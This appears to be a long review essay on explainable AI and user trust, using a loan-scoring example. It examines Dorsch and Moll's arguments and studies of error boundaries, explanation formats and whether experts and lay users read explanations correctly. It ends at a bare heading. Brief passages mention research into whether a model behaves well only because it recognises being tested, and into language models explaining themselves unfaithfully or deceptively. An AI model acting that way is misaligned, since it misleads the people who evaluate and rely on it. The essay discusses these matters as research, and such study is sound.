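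They also raise objections that don't concern the theory's logic. Deployers, they point out, routinely trust automation without knowing its inner workings. This counts against the claim that trust requires a structural model, but trust might still require a mental model of some kind. They also object that the theory doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Hoffman and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their measures alone can't show when a mental model is rich enough for the purpose. A further objection, that explanations of mechanism suit developers better than deployers, doesn't depend on this reconstruction.

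Dorsch and Moll also argue that the theory can't explain why model confidence, counterfactuals and prototypes increase perceived trust, since none of these reveals a mechanism. Hoffman and colleagues could reply that their ten questions include "What would it have done if x were different?", which a counterfactual explanation answers. Their goodness checklist also includes whether an explanation shows how reliable the tool is, so model confidence could count too. But if every useful fact about a system counts as part of a good mental model, the theory no longer predicts which kind of explanation will work best.

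### Knowing when a system makes mistakes

A second version of the theory, which Dorsch and Moll call the Theory of Mental Models Plus, replaces explanations of how a system works with explanations of when it errs. They draw it from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who define an error boundary as a function:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Here x is an input, such as a loan application, and h(x) is the model's output for it, such as "refuse". The function f gives T (true) if the output is correct and F (false) if it is not. The user's mental model is a similar function, m : x′ → {T, F}, which gives T for the inputs on which the user trusts the model. Bansal and colleagues write x′ instead of x because the user's information may differ from the model's input. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient skips their medication even though the medical records don't show it.

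An error boundary is different from a decision boundary, which separates the applications a model approves from those it refuses. The three-term loan formula gives the entire decision boundary, since the model approves every applicant with a score above zero. But nobody can tell from the formula which of those applicants will default. Learning that requires comparing the model's recommendations with what happened.

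To study how people learn error boundaries, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so nobody could use prior knowledge to spot them. Workers could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

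The payoffs determine how sure a worker should be before accepting. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. A worker who thinks Marvin is right 75% of the time should therefore press "compute".

The researchers recruited 25 workers for each condition and found that the workers came closer to the best possible play over time. In one condition, Marvin erred on all small circles and nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles. The worker didn't realise that colour was irrelevant until around the 45th round, after several more losses.

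Workers scored higher when a simple rule described Marvin's errors. For example, they did better if it erred only on objects that were "red and square" than if it also erred on those that were "small and circle". Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to consider.

Random errors also made learning harder. When Marvin was always right outside the problem region but wrong only 70% or 85% of the time inside it, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin also erred 15% of the time outside the region, that share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs probably contributed. Accepting was still the better choice outside the region, but its average value fell from 4 cents to 1 (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who lost 16 cents there also couldn't easily tell bad luck from a mistaken mental model.

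These experiments are good evidence that people do better with a system if they know when it fails. They also show that one system can be more useful than another with the same accuracy if its errors are easier to learn. But the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which may have removed some honest workers who never found the pattern. They also measured trust by whether workers accepted Marvin's answer, which is reliance rather than trust. Finally, the workers learned from immediate feedback and received no explanations, so the results can't show that explaining when a system fails would work as well.

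A loan officer gets much poorer feedback than these workers did. A bad loan may take years to default, and the officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Someone may therefore have to tell the officer where the system fails. Bansal and colleagues point out that explaining how a system works may not make clear when it will fail, and they suggest generating explanations of its error boundaries. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes that developers test how well a system performs on particular groups of cases and describe the results to users. For the loan system, a description might read "wrong on about four in ten self-employed applicants".

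Such descriptions can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues report earlier experiments in which an update made an AI more accurate overall, but the people working with it performed worse because the update introduced new errors on cases where they had learned to trust it. Researchers also don't know much about which patterns of error are hardest on users, and *Navigating AI Errors* observed in July 2026 that few studies had compared them.

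### Objections to the error-boundary version

Dorsch and Moll give this version of the argument the same logical form, so it has the same gap. Learning that a system is wrong on four in ten self-employed applicants should make the officer trust it less on those applicants. Bansal and colleagues would count that loss of trust as a success, because they want people to override the AI when it errs and they measure the combined score of the person and the AI.

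Dorsch and Moll object that people trust technology without knowing its error boundaries. You rely on your car to get you to work, they say, though you probably don't know the technical condition under which the engine would fail to start. But knowing an error boundary only means knowing when a system fails, which doesn't require knowing the technical cause. Many drivers know that their car is unreliable on cold mornings. It is also obvious when a car won't start, whereas a mistaken refusal looks just like a correct one, so the officer needs advance warning more than the driver does.

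They also argue that the definition leaves out errors in confidence. A model can be correct but overconfident, and the function f only records whether the output was correct. This is a fair criticism of the simple definition, but Bansal and colleagues mention that a more complex mental model could include probabilities and the AI's confidence. If the loan model's probabilities are accurate, a refusal with 57% confidence belongs to a group in which about 43 of every 100 are wrong, which helps a user judge where errors are likely. Dorsch and Moll reply that confidence doesn't reveal the causes of a model's errors, but the definition doesn't require a user to know them.

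Their objection about counterfactuals is stronger. In their example, a system refuses an applicant with an income of $50,000 and would have approved the same person at $60,000. From this, the deployer can't tell whether refusing a similar applicant who earns $55,000 was right. Counterfactuals show where the model's decision changes, but that point may be wrong. So if counterfactuals increase trust, knowledge of error boundaries is probably not the reason.

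Dorsch and Moll make the same objection about prototypes. It is less convincing here because an experienced officer may notice that the "most similar" applicant differs in an important way, and so suspect an error. Noticing the difference still depends on the officer's knowledge of lending, since the prototype doesn't show where the model goes wrong.

### A formal version

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion to Bansal and colleagues' paper, defines trust as the user's mental model of when the AI is right. This definition makes the first premise of Dorsch and Moll's argument automatically true, but it also makes trust a belief about reliability, which is not quite the attitude Lee and See described.

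Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, develop this approach mathematically for people who work with robots and other AI agents. They assume that a person is unsure how the agent works and has several possible models of it in mind, each with some probability. The person also has a "contract", a standard the agent should meet, based on their own idea of how to do the task. Trust increases with the probability they assign to the agent meeting the contract:

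P(contract met) = Σ P(contract met | model) × P(model)

The sum includes all the models the person considers possible. For example, the loan officer may think it equally likely that the system averages self-employed applicants' incomes over several years and that it uses only the latest year. The officer expects the system to be right on 90% of these applicants in the first case and 60% in the second. The officer's probability that the system is right about one of these applicants is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75%.

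An explanation changes how likely the officer thinks each model is. The figure rises to 90% if the officer learns that the system averages incomes, and falls to 60% if the officer learns that it uses the latest year's income. An explanation can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on what it reveals.

Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the agent meeting the contract equals the true probability. A person could satisfy this definition by luck. If the system used some third method that happened to be right 75% of the time, the officer's original trust would count as appropriate even though both of the officer's models were wrong. Jacovi and Miller's definition of warranted trust excludes such cases.

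They also separate trust from reliance. A person accepts the agent's decision if accepting it has a higher expected value than rejecting it. With the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game, the officer would need to be more than 80% sure that the system is right before accepting its decision. Learning that the system uses the latest year lowers the officer's confidence from 75% to 60%, but the officer would overrule it either way. A study that measured only reliance would miss the effect of that explanation.

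Zahedi and colleagues tested part of their framework with 123 people online. Participants read about a robot's task, then filled in a 15-item trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of the robot. Each person saw one of six videos, designed to improve or worsen their beliefs about the robot's performance, process or purpose.

| | Favourable video | Unfavourable video |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Robot lifts a heavy block: trust rose | Robot fails to lift it: trust fell |
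| Process | Robot puts the nearest purple block in a bowl: trust rose | Robot first clears red blocks off another purple block, then uses that one: trust rose |
| Purpose | Robot helps the participant's friend win a contest: trust rose | Robot helps the friend's rival: trust fell, but not significantly |

In the unfavourable process video, the robot plainly didn't do its task in the easiest way, although the researchers had told participants that it always should. Trust rose anyway, apparently because the robot got the job done. The questionnaire's score for process was the only one that didn't rise significantly. A poor process seems to matter less to people once they have seen a good result, at least when the task is moving blocks and the result is easy to see. A loan officer can't watch a loan succeed in the same way, so they may have to give more weight to process.

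The questionnaire makes some of these results hard to interpret. The items about the robot's purpose cover whether participants have faith that it will complete its task, but not whose side they think it is on, which may be why helping the rival had little effect. The items about its process include whether participants understand why the robot acted as it did, so an explanation could raise this "trust" score simply by making people feel that they understand. The link between understanding and trust would then be partly built into the measure.

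### Language models that teach their users

The explanations discussed so far are fixed displays or descriptions, and the user has to make sense of them alone. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a large language model should teach people about itself through conversation. A method counts as agentic interpretability, in their definition, if it takes the initiative in helping a person understand over several turns of dialogue. It does this by building up a mental model of the user, which helps the user form a better mental model of the language model. (Dorsch and Moll would probably call this explainability.)

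Like a good tutor, an AI system could adapt its explanation to what the user knows. If a loan officer said they had forgotten what a logistic function is, the system could instead describe the effect of debt in ordinary terms, then ask the officer to guess its recommendation for three new applicants. A wrong guess would show what to explain next. This would partly answer the complaint that the theory of mental models doesn't specify how much detail to give, since the amount could vary from user to user.

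Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind value human understanding for its own sake. They say that other approaches treat explanation as a means to something else, such as trust or finding bugs. They fear that without this understanding, people will fall further and further behind what the models can do. They share the theory's emphasis on mental models but not its conclusion about trust, and they don't claim that their approach will make people trust AI.

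The proposal includes ideas for testing but no experiments. Kim and colleagues think nobody can evaluate a mental model directly, so they would ask people to predict the language model's behaviour. If a user learned in conversation that the model prefers flowery language, researchers could show the user new answers, ask which ones the model would rate as good, and compare the user's choices with the model's ratings. Results would be hard to reproduce because every conversation goes differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism, and adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced an output.

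Kim and colleagues accept that a language model may be an unreliable source of information about how it works. They compare it to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but often can't state the rules of their grammar. They also accept that their approach relies on the model's cooperation and may be unsuitable for detecting deception. For that, they prefer methods that examine a model's internals directly.

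A system that explains itself unreliably is a particular problem for the chain that Hoffman and colleagues proposed. A language model that adapts to its user will probably be good at giving satisfying explanations, which could leave the user pleased and confident but mistaken. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could test a model's explanations by altering its internal workings during the conversation and checking whether the explanations fit the changes. A loan officer couldn't do this, but could compare the system's explanation of how it works with its recommendations on a few dozen real applications.

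## The objection that explanations are designed for developers

Machine learning experts built most of the explanations that a loan officer might see, and critics suspect that the experts built them for people like themselves. Dorsch and Moll call this the lunatics-running-the-asylum problem and think it applies directly to the theory of mental models. Whether they are right depends partly on who can actually use these explanations.

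### From bad software to bad explanations

The phrase comes from *The Inmates are Running the Asylum* (1999), by Alan Cooper, a software designer known as the father of Visual Basic. Cooper argued that executives had unintentionally put programmers and engineers in charge of high-tech products. According to ITBusiness.ca, he thinks software is too hard to use because programmers and engineers design interfaces for each other instead of for users.

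One heading in the book reads "Programmers Exchange Success for Understanding". Cooper thinks programmers will put up with some failure to know how a thing works, while most people just want to get the job done. If this is true, a developer who wants to make an AI system trustworthy will naturally think of explaining how it works, because that would reassure a developer.

In a foreword to the 2004 edition, Cooper recalls telling more than 2,500 engineers that they were the inmates, and getting a standing ovation an hour later. He blames bad software on businesses that give programmers too little time, conflicting orders and no adequate design to work from, not on the programmers themselves. He proposes designing a product's behaviour before anyone builds it, around a "persona", an invented user with particular goals.

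In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) wrote that most researchers in their own field, AI, were building explanations for themselves. They added that the experts who understand a model best are likely to be poor judges of what explains it to others. They recommended that AI researchers learn from the social sciences and test explanations on people.

Dorsch and Moll cite this paper and use "inmates" and "lunatics" interchangeably, but they criticise a theory of what an explanation should contain, whereas Miller and colleagues criticised how researchers choose and test explanations. A bank could meet Miller and colleagues' criticism and still keep the theory by testing several how-it-works explanations on its loan officers and using whichever one helped them.

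### The 2017 survey

To see whether researchers were ignoring the social sciences, Miller and colleagues went through the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one of the 23 articles, a survey of psychological research on explanation, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic.

Eleven of the 17 articles cited no social-science research on how people explain things. Four cited some, and a fifth also based its method on such research. The team couldn't classify the remaining article because they couldn't find a work it cited. Of the 14 articles the team could score on evaluation, only four used data from human behaviour.

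Miller and colleagues call their survey illustrative, and it is small. In its favour, researchers in the field had suggested the articles, so the team couldn't pick ones that suited its argument. But a low score didn't always mean that researchers had neglected users. The article that introduced LIME, the method behind many feature graphs, scored zero for its use of social science, although it included a series of experiments on how people judge explanations, which Miller and colleagues praise. The survey also didn't record whether the people in any experiment were lay users or specialists, so it can't show whom the explanations suited.

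The objection persisted after 2017. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that few papers dealt with users' different levels of AI literacy. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) repeated the objection that explanations are designed for developers and added that researchers rarely considered which explanations consumers prefer.

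### What people expect from an explanation

Miller and colleagues also summarise research on how people explain things to each other. They think the most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected. In their example, Mr Jones opened the window, and the answer "because he was hot" doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

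Suppose the loan officer asks why the system refused this applicant but approved someone yesterday with the same income and time in the job. Yesterday's applicant owed $20,000 instead of $32,000 and scored +0.3, so the answer is the debt. If the officer is instead thinking of an approved applicant with the same debt and time in the job but an income of $70,000, who scored +0.6, the answer is income, even though the feature graph shows income counting in the refused applicant's favour. The graph compares everyone with the average applicant because its designer chose that comparison, which may not be the one the officer wants.

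A contrastive answer can be short because it only has to cover the differences between two cases. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is finding out which contrast the user has in mind. Even a contrastive answer may not satisfy someone the system has surprised. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* describes an earlier experiment with a program that classified texts. Factual explanations suited people when the output matched their expectations, but when it didn't, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed to suit them.

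People also expect an explanation to give only one or two causes, and can usually fill in the rest. They judge a cause more by its relevance and usefulness than by how likely it is to be true, and they disproportionately favour simple explanations over likelier ones. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that simple explanations may work better if the main goal is to establish trust. This should concern a bank, because "Refused because of high debt" would reassure the officer just as much if the system had really relied on something else, and the officer's trust would then be unwarranted.

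Explaining is also a kind of conversation, so Miller and colleagues recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation. Roughly, speakers should say only what they believe, say no more than necessary, keep to what is relevant and put it nicely. They think charts should follow similar rules, which would count against a feature graph with forty bars. They also warn researchers against an older philosophical model in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts, which is more or less how the loan formula explains a refusal.

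These findings are evidence against explaining a whole mechanism to users at once, but they don't show that users can do without a mental model. An officer who gets a short, contrastive answer about each of fifty refusals may develop a good mental model of the system.

### Four charges and how a defender could answer them

Dorsch and Moll first object that the theory of mental models leaves no meaningful difference between explainability and interpretability, as they define them. If a good explanation describes how the system generates outputs, then an explanation that is good for a developer is also good for a loan officer.

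A defender can reply that a functional model is a mental model too. O'Reilly's *Three Different Models*, an extract from a book on software design, distinguishes how users think a product works, how the interface presents it and how the programmers built it, and says that all three would be consistent in an ideal product. That may be achievable for a text editor, but for a neural network a designer has to settle for a simplified picture that is still useful to users. Cooper also took mental models seriously. In the chapter on them in his book *About Face*, which O'Reilly's *Further Reading* recommends, he argues that an interface should fit the way users picture their task and not the way the software works inside.

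A functional account of the loan system might include the facts that it uses income, debt and time in the job, that a large debt can outweigh a good income, and that it does not use savings. An officer who knows this can predict many recommendations without seeing the formula, and can tell that an applicant with large savings deserves further review.

However, this account includes little about how the system generates outputs, so a defender who relies on it is now making the weaker claim that users need to know what a system does and what it leaves out.

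Another objection is that the theory is impractical because it requires deployers to acquire developers' expertise. One answer is to provide detail in layers. The officer's screen could show a single sentence about the debt, with the feature graph a click away and the formula a click beyond that. *Gamut*, a study of an interactive tool for inspecting models, found that data scientists already tailor explanations to particular audiences and often have to balance simplicity against completeness. But layers help only people who open them, and the clinicians in CAMO-Net's antibiotic research rarely opened the explanations available to them. Most users would probably see only the top layer, so they would depend heavily on whoever wrote it.

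That person could be an expert intermediary. A data scientist at the bank could study the model in detail and tell the officers which applicants it handles badly. The officers would then need no training in machine learning, but they would have to trust the data scientist as well as the system. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) noted that researchers had paid little attention to how people in different roles in an organisation communicate about models.

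A language model might also act as the intermediary. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how chart explanations written by language models affect people's perceived understanding and perceived trust. However, people who feel they understand a chart may still have misread it.

Dorsch and Moll also complain that the theory is vague about how much detail a mental model needs. A defender could say that this depends on the job. Officers need to know that the system ignores savings if knowing this helps them decide which refusals to overrule, but they don't need the exact weight on each year of employment if learning it makes no further difference. This gives designers a test, although they would have to repeat it for each system and each kind of user. Dorsch and Moll's own proposal, to give deployers reasons, counterfactuals and confidence, is vague in the same way because it doesn't specify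 how many reasons are enough.

The last charge, that people routinely trust automation without understanding it, doesn't refute the claim that explaining the mechanism increases trust, just as sleeping pills can work even though most people fall asleep without them. A defender could add that some of this uninformed trust is misplaced, as it was on the *Royal Majesty*. The objection still matters somewhat in practice, because if people will trust an opaque system anyway, a designer needs another reason to spend money on explaining it.

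### How well data scientists read the explanations

The objection assumes that explanations designed for developers at least work for developers. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with two popular tools, the SHAP software and a tool that charts a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as the loan formula does, but the contributions can follow curves instead of straight lines.

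The researchers first watched 11 people at a large technology company use one of the tools to examine a model that predicted income from census data. They had altered the data to create problems that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, as a careless analyst might to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

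Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were studying, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular and publicly available.

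Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness to deploy above the midpoint of the scale. When the researchers asked what the score on a chart of a single prediction represented, 5.6% of participants described it accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all, even though everyone had access to a tutorial.

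Participants who used the GAM charts read their explanations more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. So the choice of explanation mattered even within one fairly expert audience.

People who had used machine learning for longer also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But they were only slightly less inclined to find the explanations reasonable (correlation of −0.17, where 0 means no relationship). One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in income around age 38, while another with four years' experience saw the rearranged charts and noticed no "red flags".

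This study partly supports the objection, since it suggests that a loan officer with no experience of machine learning would struggle even more with such charts. But many of the people for whom developers supposedly designed the charts couldn't read them either, which suggests that replacing developers' explanations with ones for lay people would fix only part of the problem. The study also weakens the case for expert intermediaries, because a data scientist who misreads a feature graph will pass the mistake on to the bank's loan officers.

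The study has some limits as a test of working practice. The survey participants saw charts that others had prepared and couldn't explore the data themselves. A data scientist who used one of these tools daily for a year might also do much better.

### People with and without AI training

Kaur and colleagues studied only people with some experience of machine learning. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 American students taking a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education.

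Participants imagined that they were space explorers, stuck inside a dome on another planet, who depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves but displayed different explanations:

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| A reason for the action | The robot couldn't get through the boulders and needed to wait for a gap |
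| The action alone | "I will stand still" |
| Numbers alone | Five unlabelled figures, such as 1.32998974 |

The numbers were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. The program picked the action with the highest Q-value, so these values were the closest thing to an explanation of how it worked.

Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students ranked it above the other two on every measure. Friendliness was the only measure on which the lay group clearly preferred it to the robot that just announced its actions. Many lay participants liked the announcements because they were brief and confirmed that the robot was doing what it said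 it would do.

The AI students found the robot with the numbers less understandable than the one that announced its actions, but they rated it more intelligent. Several thought they could use the numbers to debug it, although the numbers showed only which action the program valued most, not why. Some lay participants were impressed for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

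These comments are a problem for the theory of mental models because the numbers made some people think better of the robot without helping them understand it. An increase in perceived trust after a technical explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation improved anyone's mental model. The comments are also a problem for the theory's critics, because the future developers were more prone than the lay group to overrate the numbers. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the students had learned in their training to associate mathematics with logic and intelligence.

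These results do not show that how-it-works explanations are useless. The researchers deliberately left the numbers unlabelled, and a display reading "move left: 1.3, stand still: 2.1" might have fared better. The popular reasons came from a program that generates plausible human-sounding rationales, not from a record of the calculation. Participants also only ranked the robots and made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong, so the study measured each group's preferences without testing whether the explanations helped them.

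Expertise can affect how people understand even a single figure. Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether it was good or bad, while data scientists thought about the types of error behind the score. A loan system can refuse good applicants or approve bad ones, and these errors have different consequences. A loan officer who sees only "80% accurate" may not think to ask which kind is more common.

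Other differences between users may matter less. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested 149 people on a system that flagged inappropriate online comments and explained its decisions. Few of their characteristics made a difference, and only age and openness to experience were related to how well they actually understood the system. A bank would probably gain more from writing and testing one good explanation for its loan officers than from tailoring explanations to each officer's personality.

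### Who uses mechanistic interpretability

Developers and researchers are the obvious audience for mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside neural networks. In 2025 its most prominent users were AI companies and safety researchers. Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models answered when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its researchers found internal activity that represented Texas, followed by activity that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with the equivalent for California, the model answered Sacramento. Later that year, Anthropic used related methods in safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to examine whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

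People outside the field have helped to evaluate this kind of research. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) measured how easily people could work out what individual units in an image-recognition network respond to. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit, then tried to pick out a new image that would also activate it strongly. A unit was considered more interpretable if participants chose correctly more often. But someone could choose correctly every time and still not know whether the network had classified a particular image correctly. The paper also warns that explanations can give people a false sense of trust in a model.

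Some researchers have used a model's internals to inform ordinary users. In 2024 a team that included the data visualisation specialists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg built a dashboard for a chatbot. It used the underlying language model's internal activity to show what the model appeared to have inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social status. People who tried it liked having this information, which helped them spot biased answers, and they didn't need to know how the researchers had extracted it. The loan officer needs more than this, because the officer has to decide whether a particular recommendation is right. Researchers do not yet seem to have given people in that position a plain-language account of a traced computation and measured whether they made better decisions.

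## The proposal to give reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

Dorsch and Moll want a system to justify its recommendations as a knowledgeable colleague would, instead of describing its mechanism. They call this the theory of epistemic quasi-partnerships ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), and argue for it as follows:

1. Decision support systems are epistemic quasi-partners, which make unique and expert contributions to a decision without the social responsibility of genuine partners.
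2. People perceive epistemic partners, quasi or genuine, as epistemically trustworthy if those partners follow sound epistemic practices when explaining their decisions.
3. Therefore, people will perceive decision support systems as epistemically trustworthy if designers build them to follow such practices.

"Quasi" means that the system is treated as though it were a partner. Dorsch and Moll think it is really a tool, since nobody can hold it socially responsible, but they find the fiction useful for working out what explanations it should give. Sound epistemic practices include giving reasons, responding to counterexamples and saying how confident one is. The loan officer trusts the scoring system only to find statistical patterns that bear on repayment, not to act morally.

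### Two hikers at a crossroads

Dorsch and Moll motivate their theory with a thought experiment. You and a partner are hiking through difficult mountains and disagree about which path to take at a crossroads. You know the terrain well but have no technical expertise, while your partner is skilled with navigation technology but knows nothing about the terrain. Dorsch and Moll say that before changing your mind, you would need to hear your partner's reasons, how the prediction would change if things were different, and how confident your partner is. You stand for the deployer, and your partner stands for the system.

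Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence could all plausibly help. But you could also ask your hiking partner whether they had allowed for last week's rockfall, and then question the answer. A loan officer with a fixed display gets only the counterfactual that a designer chose. You would probably also want to know how often your partner had been right on earlier hikes, which the proposal doesn't include.

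This argument is valid, unlike the reconstructed argument for mental models. But sound practices can lower trust. If a partner admits to being only 55% sure and relying on an old map, they are explaining the decision honestly, and you should trust the prediction less.

### The template and the refused loan

Dorsch and Moll combine reasons, counterfactuals and confidence in a template sentence. It states a recommendation, the confidence in it and the reason for it, then says how the confidence and the recommendation would change if the reason didn't hold. For the refused applicant, it could read:

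> The recommendation is to refuse the loan (confidence 57%) because the applicant owes $32,000. If the applicant owed $24,000, the recommendation would be to approve the loan (confidence 52%).

The sentence shows how close the decision was, but not that the applicant's income and time in the job both favoured approval.

The template also works only when one reason decides the case. Suppose another applicant has the same debt and time in the job but earns only $30,000. The score is −1.8, so the model recommends refusal with 86% confidence. If this applicant owed nothing, the score would be −0.2 and the model would still recommend refusal, with 55% confidence, so no change in debt can truthfully fill in the last part of the template. The designer would have to name two reasons or write "even with no debt, the recommendation would be to refuse". The second option is probably more useful to the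 officer.

### Anthropomorphism and the word "quasi"

The nearest rival is what Dorsch and Moll call the theory of anthropomorphism, for which they cite research on voice assistants. It holds that people trust human behaviour when it has a rational explanation, and that they treat decision support systems as though they were human. If so, people will see a system as trustworthy if it seems to be a human-like decision-maker that gives good reasons.

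Dorsch and Moll accept that this theory fits the evidence, since people explain their decisions with reasons, examples and statements of confidence, but they object on ethical grounds. A human-like design may work by exploiting people's bias towards anyone who looks and talks like them, and may lead them to believe a machine has qualities it lacks. Designing a machine this way only to raise perceived trust can amount to manipulation.

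Adding "quasi" doesn't remove this objection, because the word describes how designers think about the system and doesn't change what the officer sees on screen. An officer who reads "I am 90% confident" can't tell that the designer regarded the "I" as a fiction. Dorsch and Moll use that phrase to illustrate their approach, although their full template is impersonal.

A better argument for the proposal is that the officer can use a reason, a counterfactual and a confidence figure to check a recommendation. These would be just as useful in a plain table, so the argument justifies giving the officer the information but not presenting it as a partner's testimony. A human partner who gives a bad reason can lose their reputation or their job, which is partly why other people can rely on what they say. A quasi-partner can't be held responsible in this way, so its reasons need some other backing,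 such as testing.

Dorsch and Moll acknowledge that they haven't settled the matter, and they defer the question of whether it is unethical to try to increase trust in machines at all. Both theories fit the existing results, so choosing between them would take a new experiment. Researchers could give two groups identical reasons, counterfactuals and confidence figures, with one group getting them from a chatty assistant with a name and the other from an impersonal notice. The theory of anthropomorphism predicts more trust in the assistant, while the theory of quasi-partnerships gives no reason to expect a difference.

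### The evidence behind the proposal

Most of the supporting evidence comes from one task, in which people use facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone has a high income. Dorsch and Moll focus on this task so they can compare studies of similar models on the same problem, and they leave other settings for future research. But the theory is about experts like the loan officer, and people guessing strangers' incomes have little of the special knowledge that made the hiker worth arguing with.

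Dorsch and Moll also emphasise the wording, citing Zhang and colleagues' finding that a sentence about the model's confidence was better for calibrating trust than a feature graph. However, the sentence and the graph differed in content as well as form, so the comparison can't show that the sentence form made the difference. In an experiment by Thao Le and colleagues, a chart of counterfactuals did slightly better than a text version. Dorsch and Moll conclude that designers should present counterfactuals graphically if possible, but their own template does not.

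Dorsch and Moll also use wording to explain why two studies of anchors, the if-then rules described earlier, had different results. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's output for new cases, but Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found no significant improvement. Dorsch and Moll note that the first team labelled the "if" and "then" parts of each rule and the second did not. The labels may explain the difference, but Dorsch and Moll proposed this after seeing the results, and the participants differed too. Showing people the same rules with and without the labels would test the explanation directly.

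Designers who judge an explanation by whether it raises perceived trust may also reward explanations that raise unwarranted trust. A bank could apply Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust by running a trial in which it secretly swaps the system's reasons between applicants and checks whether its officers' trust falls.

### Nearby counterfactuals, confidence and fidelity

Dorsch presented the theory to a responsible AI discussion group in Prague. In April 2025, Peleška and Krutský, two doctoral students at the Czech Technical University, published a response in *John Dorsch*. They are sympathetic to the theory but raise three difficulties.

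One problem is that counterfactuals are supposed to describe "nearby" possibilities, meaning small changes that would alter the outcome, but it is hard to say what counts as nearby. The refused applicant's score would reach zero, the tipping point, with $5,000 more income, $6,000 less debt or three more years in the job. These are changes of 9%, 19% and 43%, so income is the nearest in percentage terms. Yet the applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt than to get a raise. In Dorsch's child welfare example, the change is one more phone call about a family, and there is no obvious scale for measuring how near that is. Dorsch acknowledges the problem but considers such counterfactuals essential.

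The designer's choice also affects how much a factor seems to matter. The model would approve the loan with 52% confidence if the debt were $24,000, and with 69% confidence if it were $10,000, the average. Both statements are true, but the second makes the debt seem far more decisive.

Peleška and Krutský also doubt that a system can often give a confidence figure for each prediction, because most measures, such as accuracy, apply to a model as a whole. Dorsch and Moll invite this criticism when they suggest that the percentages in their template could be accuracy scores. A model that is right on 80% of applications doesn't become less accurate because one applicant's debt changes, so the template needs a probability for each case. Many models, including the loan model, produce one. It is harder to establish whether those probabilities match how often the model is right, because a bank can't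 easily check this for loans it never made. Dorsch and Moll accept that their approach applies only where reliable confidence scores are possible and the predictions can be explained in human terms.

Finally, Peleška and Krutský call for a fidelity condition, which would require explanations to reflect the model's actual reasoning, not a generic or oversimplified version of it. A reason can be false even if, as Dorsch and Moll assume, the machine can't lie or intentionally mislead. The sentence about the $32,000 debt is faithful because it comes from the loan formula. If the bank used a neural network and had a separate program write the reasons, that program might give debt as the reason whenever debt was high, even if the network had relied on something else.

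The counterfactual is easier to check than the reason. Someone at the bank can change the debt to $24,000, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would confirm that debt makes a difference, but not that it mattered most. Without a requirement that reasons reflect how the system reached its recommendations, a system could satisfy Dorsch and Moll's theory by giving convincing reasons that had nothing to do with them.

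### Evidence for and against each option

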